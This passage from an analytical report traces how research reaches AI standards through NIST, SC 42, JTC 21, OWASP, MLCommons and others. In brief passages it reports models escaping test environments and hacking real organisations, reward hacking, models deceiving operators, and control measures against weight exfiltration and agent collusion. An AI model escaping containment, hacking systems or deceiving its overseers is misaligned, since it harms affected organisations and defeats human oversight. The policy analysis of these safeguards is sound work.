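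Companies have commercial reasons to take part. In slides on the second edition, Vassilev says one purpose of the new index is to help industry build products that check compliance. A security company on the author list may later sell such products. Anderson and Fordyce wrote on Cisco's blog that Cisco works with NIST and the UK AI Security Institute to create and improve shared standards. These commercial interests are a reason for academics and government institutes to be among the authors too, though they don't make the classification wrong.

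Co-authorship is especially useful for government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, because none of them has liaison status with SC 42. At NIST, Xander Davies has been a named author since 2025.

### Researchers inside NIST

AI 800-5 (Riggs et al.) summarises the responses to NIST's January 2026 request on AI agents. Maia Hamin co-wrote it, and she also co-wrote the draft taxonomy on agentic systems that NIST published six months later. At least one person who worked on the draft therefore knew the responses well. That doesn't show that any particular comment changed the draft, but a respondent could now compare her submission with the new index and, before 18 December, point out what is missing.

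Some influential staff don't appear on author lists. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. His name is on none of the five versions of the taxonomy, so readers couldn't tell from the author lists whether he influenced it.

Peter Cihon's 2019 report *Standards for AI Governance* was an early case for researchers to take part in standards work. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published it, wrote in its summary that "concerned researchers should consider engaging". Cihon worried that competition between countries and laboratories would lead them to invest too little in safety. He argued that international standards could build trust between them and help them share information about dangers. In *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post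 announcing the report, he pointed out that leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the work at ISO and IEEE.

A reader who had worked on energy efficiency standards replied that national standards sometimes become international ones, as had often happened with the US Energy Star programme. If AI standards follow the same pattern, work with NIST could also serve Cihon's international aim.

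AI 800-5 also lists a Peter Cihon as an author. If he wrote the 2019 report, he followed his own advice. But NIST's page for AI 800-5 has no biographies, and a shared name doesn't prove that they are the same person.

### What citations leave out

The final version cites no research for perhaps its most important change from the 2023 draft. In the draft, Oprea and Vassilev warned that chatbots "should not be deployed" for purposes where people have to rely heavily on them. In the final version, Vassilev and colleagues allowed such uses "with abundance of caution and continuous monitoring". The only citation in the passage supports a statement that chatbots had progressed on certain tasks. The change came after a long comment period and after two authors from a security company had joined, but nothing public shows who wanted it or why.

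A citation in a taxonomy also has less practical force than one in a test standard. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable. A researcher who shows that developers can train for a fixed list of distortions might get the weakness named in the taxonomy and her paper cited. That would make the problem easier to discuss and to find in a search, but it would not require testers to use unseen distortions or limit how much accuracy a system may lose.

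NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, and it could gain more force if they build on it. According to Vassilev, the index makes it easier for others to refer to particular attacks and defences. If a consensus standard from SC 42 or JTC 21 required developers to test for NISTAML.015, Greshake's research would have helped to shape that requirement, even if the standard cited only NIST. Because such standards rarely cite research papers, searching them for NIST's terms and identifiers is likely to reveal more than searching for the papers. A matching identifier would be strong evidence that a standard drew on the taxonomy, whereas a common term such as "data poisoning" could easily have come from elsewhere.

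## What workshops and NIST's early drafts for standards bodies have produced

NIST often holds a workshop before it has a draft to comment on. Since 2025 it has also tried writing standards proposals in public, before any standards body has a project on the subject. Researchers can take part in both without a committee seat, while a document's scope is still undecided.

### The incident workshop of May 2026

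On 14 May 2026, NIST held a one-day workshop on AI incidents at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The subject came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to include AI in the standards and best practices that incident response teams use. NIST said beforehand that the outcomes would inform guidance from its Information Technology Laboratory and its AI centre.

The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divided incidents into two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model. In the second, people misuse the system or it malfunctions, and harm results. The slides listed reward hacking as an example of malfunction, so a topic from safety research was in scope before anyone in the audience spoke. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

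Most of the day consisted of talks. Security staff from CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services spoke about attacks on AI systems, a panel discussed who is responsible when an agent causes an incident, and short talks covered existing guidance. The audience could contribute mainly during an hour of breakout sessions in four groups. If all of the roughly 400 participants had joined, each group would have had about 100 people, with an average of 36 seconds for each person to speak.

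Invited speaker Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, had much more time. His keynote slot was 40 minutes, on which AI risks appear most severe and how organisations respond to them, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Other speakers included the head of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, and an engineer from Carnegie Mellon University. A researcher with results on incidents would probably do better to offer NIST a talk than to rely on the breakout session.

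NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, nearly six months later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing it, summarises the areas for future work. Several of them were already in NIST's plans on the morning of the workshop:

| NIST's plan or programme, 14 May | Future work, IR 8621 |
|---|---|
| Update incident response practices for attacks on AI | Update NIST's incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61 |
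| Write recommendations on misuse and malfunction | Explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents |
| Panel on roles and responsibilities | Clarify responsibilities among developers, deployers and users |
| Frontier Model Forum talk on sharing information | Information sharing about incidents |
| No separate item | Monitoring and evidence collection |

The first three rows are poor evidence that participants changed anything, because NIST had chosen those subjects itself. Information sharing is a better candidate. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for that talk, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body. But the match is weak, because NIST had invited the Forum to speak and information sharing is a standard topic in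 cybersecurity.

In its notice, NIST credits "stakeholder insights" in general. That is a third-level trace for the workshop as a whole, but no single speaker can use it to show that their talk made a difference.

A revision of SP 800-61 would be a better test. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that NIST issued the guide in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025. Another revision soon would be unusually quick, since the last two were 13 years apart. If NIST publishes a draft, as it usually does, participants can compare it with the slides from May.

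### Did the workshop feed the October practices?

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their ten practices on agents that exceed their instructions. This was five months after the workshop and 17 days before the notice about IR 8621. The agencies don't mention the workshop in their introduction, nor does the NSA in its press release (NSA, 2026).

One idea does seem to have carried over. In their May slides, Raunak and Cihon described AI as the "object" of a cybersecurity incident and the "subject" of an incident of misuse or malfunction. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA drew nearly the same distinction in a footnote, explaining that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or its data. However, the slides came from NIST's own staff, and Cihon worked at the centre that later co-wrote the practices, so the similarity shows continuity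 inside NIST rather than influence from the audience.

Other parts of the definition changed. The May version covered only incidents that caused harm. The October version also covers incidents that affect no outside party, and the agencies define near-misses separately. The October version leaves out deliberate misuse, which had been half of the second category. Someone in a breakout group may have argued for counting harmless failures, and notes from those sessions would show whether anyone did.

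Events over the summer explain the new focus better than the workshop does. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said their models escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations. Raunak and Cihon had not included such escapes in their examples. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, where the escapes happened, and their advice on sealing off test environments addresses the same failures.

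Much of this advice will be familiar to researchers in AI control, who study how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its overseers. The agencies recommend restricting the channels through which an agent could copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limiting communication between agents. They also want developers to test the controls against attacks by people and AI systems before relying on them. According to Johnson, they caution against relying on AI systems alone to monitor other AI systems, a practice that METR's president had told Congress earlier that month was close to standard in the industry.

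Some of these measures, such as limiting access to what a task requires, are much older than AI control research. That research may well have reached the drafters, but the advice is worded too generally to show it.

The practices apparently had no public comment stage. The agencies released them as version 1.0, and neither their introduction nor the NSA's release mentions an earlier draft. By contrast, NIST says the same centre asked for public comments on its draft about measuring uplift. The summer's escapes gave the agencies an obvious reason to hurry, but outsiders lost the chance to correct the text before companies began using it.

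A later version is still possible. The agencies' areas for future work include how to score the severity of incidents and how to use AI systems for red-teaming when critical systems are involved. A researcher with evidence on either could send it to NIST's address for incident work without waiting for a formal request.

### How NIST makes a zero draft

NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025 to deal with two complaints it kept hearing: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. NIST describes the process in these steps:

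1. NIST proposes topics and asks which to prioritise, how to limit them and what existing work to use.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. After receiving comments, it writes a draft, and it revises the draft after further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

People can send comments by email, and organisations can offer to host listening sessions, where NIST staff hear from a group directly. A safety organisation could use one to bring together several researchers who have no time to write separate comments. NIST also takes input from a working group of federal agencies and from its AI consortium.

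NIST offered four topics and chose two. It set aside technical measures for the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks, and a map of concepts for AI systems and the people involved with them. It may return to both if it extends the pilot. The chosen topics have moved at different speeds:

| | Documentation of models and datasets | Testing and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | September 2025 | 2025, with feedback until 12 September |
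| First full draft | July 2026, with comments until 16 September | None by 30 July 2026 |
| Scope | Fields that public documentation should or could include | General framework, without a focus on particular methods |
| Submission to a standards body | Still planned on 30 July 2026 | Still planned on 30 July 2026 |

NIST's first full draft is AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It offers templates so that readers can compare the documentation of different models and datasets. NIST said its next revision might be the final one. It may still consider comments sent after the September deadline when it contributes to later standards work, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

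By early December 2026, no zero draft was publicly known to have become a proposal or working text at SC 42, so it is not yet known how much of NIST's wording SC 42 would keep. NIST has not committed to SC 42 and refers only to a standards developing organisation. If it chooses SC 42, the proposal would probably go through the American mirror committee and ANSI, since NIST is not a member. It would then need the usual vote and experts from enough countries.

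ANSI knows the project well. Jesse Dunietz, who co-wrote the draft, prepared slides about the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, for ANSI's 2026 summit. That may help with the American position, but other countries still have to support the standard.

NIST expects a standards body to change the draft. One likely change is to turn some of its recommendations into requirements. The draft's stated scope covers fields that documentation "should or could" include, and in ISO standards "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. SC 42 would have to make some of those fields mandatory if it wanted a standard that an auditor could check companies against, and countries could easily disagree about which ones.

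A zero draft can also affect a standard without becoming a proposal. NIST wants its text on testing to fit with existing ISO/IEC testing standards, and its staff already contribute to SC 42's testing series. They could bring a paragraph from the outline to a working group on an existing project, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

### Does early input change the scope or the wording?

So far the zero drafts give more evidence of changes in scope. NIST chose the two topics based on comments, then adjusted them to reduce overlap with existing projects. It originally described the first topic as documentation about "system and data characteristics" for people who work with AI. By September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) had narrowed this to datasets and models. The July 2026 draft is narrower again, covering documentation for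 the public.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, had asked for something close to the second change. In its October 2025 comments on the outline, it wrote that public-facing documentation "could benefit from greater standardization". By March 2026, NIST was describing the topic as public documentation. This is a second-level trace of moderate strength. The timing is consistent with the Chamber's comments having influenced NIST, but the outline already discussed public documentation, and other commenters may have wanted the same thing.

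The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was less successful. It wanted the draft to cover whole AI systems as well as their parts, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, but NIST's stated scope in July 2026 still mentioned only models and datasets. Covering whole systems matters for safety because a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's servers, and documentation of the model alone may not show this.

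These are only two cases, but they suggest that early input can help NIST narrow a topic and that it is harder to get NIST to widen one again. One reason may be that a narrower topic is easier to finish and less likely to overlap with an existing SC 42 project.

NIST does not plan to focus on specific test methods in its testing draft, so a proposal for a better robustness test would probably fall outside the draft's scope. But NIST does plan to include "methodological constraints". The researcher who wants to stop developers from training on a fixed list of distortions could propose a constraint that, in any test, evaluators should include inputs the developer could not have prepared for. This would leave out the details of her method but cover many more systems.

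Changes in scope are also easier to see than changes in wording. NIST publishes the scope of each zero draft on its website, and national bodies such as BSI sometimes post the scope of a proposed standard. To find changes in wording, someone would have to compare the outline, every NIST draft and the emailed comments, then follow the text through SC 42. NIST makes the comments part of the public record, but SC 42 does not publish its drafts or its answers to comments. Early input could therefore be changing more wording than outsiders can detect.

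The breakout groups' notes would be the most useful record of the workshop, because they would show what people asked for before NIST wrote IR 8621. The finished report shows only what NIST chose to keep.

### The NIST consortium

NIST set up a consortium alongside the US AI Safety Institute to get regular outside help. In November 2023 it invited organisations to describe the expertise, data, models or other resources they could contribute. Those it accepted signed a cooperative research agreement. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and non-profits. Individual researchers could take part only through a member organisation.

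The consortium's working groups covered subjects close to safety research, including red-teaming, tests of dangerous capabilities and risk management for generative AI. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that, after the change of administration, NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. By March 2026 NIST was calling it simply the "NIST AI consortium".

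NIST still listed the consortium that month as a source of input for the zero drafts. This is the clearest link between the consortium and a possible standard, but NIST doesn't identify what any member contributed, so this too is a third-level trace at most. A researcher at a member organisation may get easier access to NIST staff. If she also wants evidence of her influence, she could email her main points, because emailed comments become part of the public record.

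### Government AI institutes as a route into SC 42

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argued that government AI safety institutes were well placed to bring safety research into standards because they have their own technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and the standing to bring companies and researchers together. She proposed three arrangements that could run side by side: cooperation among the countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration on AI, a track between those countries and China, and a globally inclusive track.

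The American institute has since developed differently from what Fort had in mind. According to NIST's slides of March 2026, the Information Technology Laboratory leads on international standards, while the AI centre tests models and develops security best practices. The two work together, and the centre's Peter Cihon shared the opening session of the incident workshop with a colleague from the laboratory. But a researcher who wants NIST's help with an SC 42 clause should probably approach the laboratory's standards team first.

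American policy has also moved away from the track with China. The AI Action Plan calls for using the US position in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". Experts from both countries can still work on the same text because both take part in SC 42, but that is much less than a joint effort on safety.

The best example supporting Fort's argument so far is Singapore's SC 42 proposal on testing generative text systems, which cites the institutes' joint tests. The institutes' work thus reached the committee through a national body. The example will be much stronger if the published specification includes a procedure that the institutes developed in those tests.

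Japan's AI Safety Institute shows how an institute can also influence standards through NIST. One of its researchers, Nimura Kazuaki, spoke at the incident workshop. The institute argues in its guide to incident response that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasons people cannot observe and whose abnormal behaviour they cannot control. It proposes judging a system by how well people can see what it is doing and how well they can contain it.

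NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, which Japan AISI criticised. If the revision adds observability and containment as paired criteria, it would be a fairly distinctive match with the idea presented at the workshop, and the workshop programme would show that NIST had the chance to hear the idea before making the change.

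## Accounts from people and organisations inside the committees

SC 42 and JTC 21 keep their working papers confidential, so outsiders mostly depend on participants' written accounts of their own work to learn how a clause came about. Some of these accounts are precise enough to compare with a draft or a published standard.

### OWASP's pages on AI security

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Rob van der Veer, of the firm Software Improvement Group, founded its AI Exchange in 2022. The Exchange is an online guide of more than 300 pages to attacks on AI systems and defences against them. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* set a goal of contributing this text to the AI Act standards and to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security. ISO/IEC 27090 belongs to SC 27, the ISO/IEC committee on information security,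 rather than SC 42.

Van der Veer first took part through the Dutch national body. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (van der Veer, 2024), he told OWASP's board that this wasn't enough, because OWASP's role depended completely on him and some participants did not take it seriously, as OWASP isn't an official standards organisation. OWASP applied for liaison status with CEN and CENELEC in January 2024, and the European countries approved the application after six weeks. The status costs OWASP about $700 a year per working group and lets it send other experts to meetings. Van der Veer later became a co-editor in JTC 21's cybersecurity group, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, and is also OWASP's official liaison.

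OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the European cybersecurity draft, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. But the edition of prEN 18282 from DIN (2026) has only 57 pages, and the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from ISO/IEC (2025) has 46. The drafters may have condensed OWASP's material, and a page of a standard may hold more words than a page of OWASP's. The figure of 70 can only be the length of what OWASP submitted, and it doesn't show how much the committees kept.

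There is a second reason for doubt in the European case. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February 2025 that OWASP had successfully contributed its framework and that the working group had approved the draft. But at the end of that year, after the Commission's review, the drafting team was comprehensively rewriting the text. The version that went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 may therefore contain much less of OWASP's work than the approved draft did.

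Part of the enquiry version of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is free to read. It groups defences under data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. This structure comes almost word for word from Article 15(5) of the AI Act, so it is not evidence of OWASP's influence.

CEN-CENELEC credits its definitions of a data poisoning attack and model theft, with small changes, to the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so text did pass from the international standard to the European one. If OWASP wrote those definitions, it influenced both documents, but no public source identifies who wrote them. The ISO/IEC draft also defines indirect prompt injection, an attack that Kai Greshake and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, but gives no source. Research has clearly reached this draft, though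 it could have come through OWASP, NIST's taxonomy, or an expert who had read the paper.

ISO/IEC (2026) published the finished ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October. The standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, and its references include academic research, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. OWASP and NIST both cover many of the same threats.

Someone with a copy of the standard could test OWASP's claim by looking for unusual phrases that appeared in the AI Exchange first. The Exchange is on GitHub, which keeps dated versions of the text. The test needs those dates because OWASP also planned to move research from its work on the European standard back into the Exchange in 2026, so wording that matches today's version could have come from the standards work. Until someone makes the comparison, OWASP's influence on both texts remains a fourth-level trace,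 although van der Veer's post as co-editor makes it more plausible than most.

OWASP's liaison status also gives a way to contribute to people who would otherwise have none. OWASP credits 17 people with reviewing the EU AI Act standard in summer 2026. Eleven of them are in the United States or Nigeria, which have no national body in CEN or CENELEC. A researcher in California who studies attacks on models could also take part by joining the project and sending comments through it.

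But she would need a finding about attackers. The European draft covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter or exploit a system. ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding accidents and insider threats. Evidence that a model deceives its operator when nobody has attacked it would probably fall outside both documents.

### MLCommons and the testing standards

MLCommons runs benchmarks for the speed (MLPerf) and safety (AILuminate) of AI systems, and takes part in SC 42 as a liaison. In a post after the committee's plenary in Sydney, it says two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods.

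This claim is easier to check than OWASP's because anyone can buy Part 2 and look for the reference. If it is there, MLCommons has a first-level trace. Part 3 needs more care because it has had two final drafts, and a citation in one may be missing from the next. For now, MLCommons is the only source for both claims.

Even a confirmed citation would have a limited effect, because a company that reads about a benchmark as an example can choose another one, or none. The citation may still help MLCommons, since a buyer who wants a supplier to test its system may well ask for the benchmark that the standard mentions. MLCommons says that ISO sets broad objectives and benchmarking organisations turn them into precise measurements. That is a reasonable way to keep tests up to date, but it leaves the most consequential choices to organisations like MLCommons.

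MLCommons is also working on ISO/IEC 42003, which will guide companies in applying the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons wants companies to run benchmarks throughout a system's life, not just before release. This could catch a model that gets worse after an update, and it would also increase demand for benchmarks.

Its other current project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, where it wants to help define what makes a benchmark useful. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that Singapore had proposed the document. The document's editor comes from SaferAI. MLCommons mentions neither Singapore nor SaferAI in its post. When the specification appears, at least these three could truthfully say that they contributed, and outsiders will be unable to tell how much each did.

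Researchers can join MLCommons's working group on AI risk and reliability without going through ISO's procedures. The group develops benchmarks and methods that MLCommons then takes to the committee. This suits researchers who have a good test but don't want to spend years in standards meetings, though they would have to rely on MLCommons to present it well.

### SaferAI's drafting posts

The editor is James Gealy, SaferAI's standardisation lead. He is also co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. No other organisation concerned mainly with AI risk is known to hold two such posts. Gealy came from the American and European space industries, not machine learning research. Over fifteen years there, he trained satellite operators and tested spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station, according to the OECD's profile *James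 Gealy*. Risk management standards borrow heavily from that kind of engineering, so his background may have helped him more than publishing AI papers would have.

SaferAI's route was through national delegations. What it offered is harder to establish, because neither profile identifies any text that Gealy wrote or proposed.

The public description of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, shows that some of the draft's wording came from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* says the document requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels", a phrase that also appears in the scope of ISO 14971. The process it describes, from identifying hazards to monitoring controls, also follows ISO 14971 closely, with AI providers in place of device manufacturers. In 2024 ETUC had reported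 that the working group expected to use material from medical device standards. The match is long and distinctive, so we can trace this part of the draft to ISO 14971 much more confidently than we can trace any part of it to a safety researcher.

The draft standard sets no fixed risk level. In April 2024, at a workshop held by SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, several civil society groups wanted the code to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, as other industries do. The code is a different document, and nothing public shows whether Gealy wanted such limits in the standard. Still, their absence from the draft is a reason not to assume that a safety organisation with a leading post can write its preferred limits into a standard.

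Many other people worked on the text. By December 2025, the group was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled comments, according to ETUC. The draft may change again, since DIN took German comments on it until 11 November 2026. There is good evidence that Gealy held his posts, but none showing his effect on particular clauses.

### The AI Standards Lab and the risk catalogue

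Koen Holtman started the AI Standards Lab in March 2023 as a pilot at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. The Lab wanted to hire two or three analysts to review the literature on AI safety and rewrite it as "risk checklists" for JTC 21, covering sources of risk, possible harms and countermeasures. It also hoped to convert parts of the Berkeley risk management profile for general-purpose AI, which NIST's taxonomy recommends.

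The Lab offered $25 to $35 an hour for 8 to 12 months of full-time work. At 160 hours a month, that is $32,000 to $67,000 per analyst, far more than OWASP's liaison fee. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, records a $200,000 grant to the Lab for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks.

The checklists seemed to fit an annex called the "Risk Catalogue", which the working group on risk management was planning in May 2024. ETUC reported that Holtman, whom it listed under the Netherlands, had written a style guide to help newcomers contribute to the annex. Committee experts could share the guide with outsiders, who could then draft text together and pass it to an expert inside. This was a sensible way to work within the confidentiality rules, because the guide explained how to write a contribution and outsiders could do so without seeing the draft.

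The working group also used PLOT4ai, a public library of AI threats by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, to fill the catalogue.

Because of the deadline, the group had set the catalogue contributions aside by December 2025. The separate checklist that has probably replaced the annex was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The Lab's material may still appear in that checklist, but more than three years after the Lab started, no published standard is known to contain it.

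Barberá's trace is slightly better than the Lab's. ETUC's newsletter said the working group was using her library, and because a JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter, that statement is close to a third-level trace. The public record for the Lab contains a plan and a style guide, but no text that the group is known to have accepted.

### The trade unions' comments

ETUC takes part as an Annex III organisation. Its task forces of trade unionists and specialists prepare its comments and support the union experts in the working groups. In June 2025 JTC 21 put its drafts on risk management and quality management to an internal ballot. ETUC's task force on AI met on 13 June, combined its members' comments and sent them to the working group, as ETUC (2025) described in its standardisation newsletter.

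The quality management standard has since been published as EN 18286. We don't know what the unions asked for in it or which of their comments the group accepted. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* repeats ETUC's account almost word for word, so we can't treat it as independent confirmation, and it says only that the group was dealing with the comments it had received. ETUC does not claim that any clause changed. There is therefore no trace of influence so far, even at the fourth level.

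The unions did better in a case outside AI. In 2018, unions and employers in hairdressing found that no gloves on the market gave hairdressers the best possible protection. They started a standards project with glove manufacturers, and laboratories tried out the proposed requirements and test methods. The project led to EN ISO 374-6:2025, a European and international standard. A whole standard that the unions helped start is far more convincing evidence of their influence than a comment on someone else's text.

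The standard for hairdressers' gloves took seven years, and the employers wanted it too. Safety researchers who want developers to run an expensive new test may get less support from industry. ETUC also overstated the outcome when it wrote that all hairdressers' gloves in Europe would have to comply, since harmonised standards are voluntary.

### Academic methods in the robustness series

Within SC 42's work, the influence of research is most likely to show up in ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which testers use to try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined range. For example, a tester might prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1 per cent can't make a system misread a road sign. Guy Katz and colleagues published one such method, Reluplex, in 2017.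 That timing is consistent with research having shaped the standard, but many groups were working on similar proofs, so the shared subject alone doesn't show whose papers the drafters used.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate how often the system fails by testing it on a sample of inputs. ETUC describes the document as guidance on how to "select, apply and manage" such methods, and says the ballot on its draft was open in December 2025.

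If a tester draws n distortions at random and the system handles all of them correctly, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1 per cent after 300 successes and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. This method would suit the researcher who wants testers to use unseen distortions, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who will look for the rare input that fails. To assess that risk, the tester needs a formal proof or a deliberate attack, and formal proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

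Statisticians have used exact bounds of this kind since the 1930s, so if part 3 contains one, the drafters could have taken it from either a textbook or a recent machine learning paper. An unusual sampling procedure or a citation would be better evidence of the source. The scope of the series matches a field of research, which isn't enough to trace it to a particular paper or researcher.

Van der Veer is the named lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, the standard on the life cycle of AI systems. In his slides, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024), he justified the standard with a finding from his employer's benchmark report that AI work often lacks good software engineering practices. This was the company's own research, and it explains why he thought the standard was necessary but not where its clauses came from.

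### Why the accounts lean towards success

Van der Veer was unusually frank about motives in his messages to OWASP's board. In 2024 he listed "great exposure for OWASP" among the reasons to become a liaison, and in February 2025 he proposed a press release with the message that OWASP was leading the way in practical AI standards. This is not improper, since a non-profit needs members and sponsors. But organisations announce it when a working group approves their text, and they have little reason to issue a correction when the drafters rewrite it.

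The other accounts also had purposes that could bias them. MLCommons was inviting readers to join its working groups, the AI Standards Lab was advertising jobs, and ETUC was reporting on a project that the European Commission helps to fund. Statements that don't serve such a purpose deserve more trust. Van der Veer gained little by telling the board that committee members had doubted OWASP's standing, so that part of his account is probably accurate.

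Accounts of setbacks are much harder to find. The delay to the risk catalogue is public only because ETUC described the plan in one newsletter and mentioned 19 months later that the group had set the contributions aside. Someone who read only the first issue would have counted the catalogue as a success. Experts who gave up after a year of meetings have even less reason to write about it, and explaining who rejected their text might break the confidentiality rules.

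The accounts are also not fully independent. The same few people appear in several of them, so two organisations that report the same success may be relying on one person's account of it. Van der Veer worked on both security standards and is OWASP's link to one of them. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, whom StandICT.eu lists as a convenor in connection with the risk management draft, is also a contributor to OWASP's AI Exchange.

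### What the stronger cases have in common

OWASP and MLCommons have the best claims to have changed a text, and both brought material that they had already developed. Drafting posts and long attendance are the other obvious candidates for an explanation:

| Case | Ready-made material | Drafting post | Involved since | Trace so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Yes, free to reuse | Co-editor | 2024 or earlier | Fourth level |
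| MLCommons | Yes, benchmarks | None known | Not stated | Fourth level, easy to check |
| SaferAI | None public | Co-project leader and editor | Not stated | Posts confirmed, no clause identified |
| AI Standards Lab | Planned checklists | None known | 2023 | No published text |
| Trade unions | Comments on drafts | None known | 2023 or earlier | None |

Committees are short of material, so a group with an empty section and a deadline will probably welcome a usable draft. Van der Veer wrote that CEN and CENELEC needed outside experts on AI security, and in December 2025 ETUC reported that JTC 21's project on datasets still needed more contributions. The AI Standards Lab prepared material for a group that wanted it, but that was not enough once the group dropped the annex. It is therefore better to contribute to the main body of a standard where possible, since annexes are easier to postpone.

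The evidence on drafting posts is more ambiguous. Editors influence the wording, but a committee may choose someone as editor because they have already supplied good text, so the post may partly reflect earlier influence. MLCommons appears to have got its benchmarks cited without holding a drafting post.

Experts who attend for a long time nearly always need someone to fund them. Software Improvement Group employs van der Veer, and SaferAI employs Gealy. The EU-funded StandICT programme supports other experts. StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21* lists the risk management and cybersecurity standards as one fellow's main priorities. Funding may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of persistence.

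Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when most of them are known because the organisations chose to publicise their work. Suppose 20 organisations bring ready-made text and 20 bring only comments, and two in each group get something into a standard. If both successful organisations with ready-made text write about it, but only one of the successful commenters does, the public record will show twice as many successes for ready-made text, even though 10 per cent of each group succeeded. To find the real rates, someone would need the committee secretariats' records of everything people submitted to a working group and what became of it.

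## Counts, interviews and official inquiries on who shapes the text

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the people who write their AI standards, so outsiders have had to identify them by other means. The best-known attempt is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU. Of the JTC 21 participants the group could identify, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies.

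### How the Observatory counted

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no reply. It then searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and recorded everyone who claimed to take part. It added people whom others described as participants, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. This produced 143 names:

| Group | People | Share |
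|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| No category given | 29 | 20% |

The last group may include staff of public authorities and national standards bodies, but the Observatory doesn't explain it.

Several insiders told the Observatory that its list looked accurate, though it couldn't confirm every name. The count may still overstate the share of consultants, because they can win clients by advertising their JTC 21 membership online, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, which seems too confident.

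It is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57 people, and companies and consultancies held between 39 per cent of the seats (if none of the 57 came from them) and 68 per cent (if all did).

The figures for national committees are more reliable, because a few national bodies publish lists of their members. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society and about one in five were academics. On the French committee, 4 per cent came from civil society and 18 per cent were academics, so a university researcher would not be unusual on either. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. National committees decide how their countries vote, so the imbalance matters more there than in a JTC 21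 working group.

Most members do little of the work. An officer of one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. If that is typical, a researcher willing to draft text would be one of about six people doing so, however many companies are listed.

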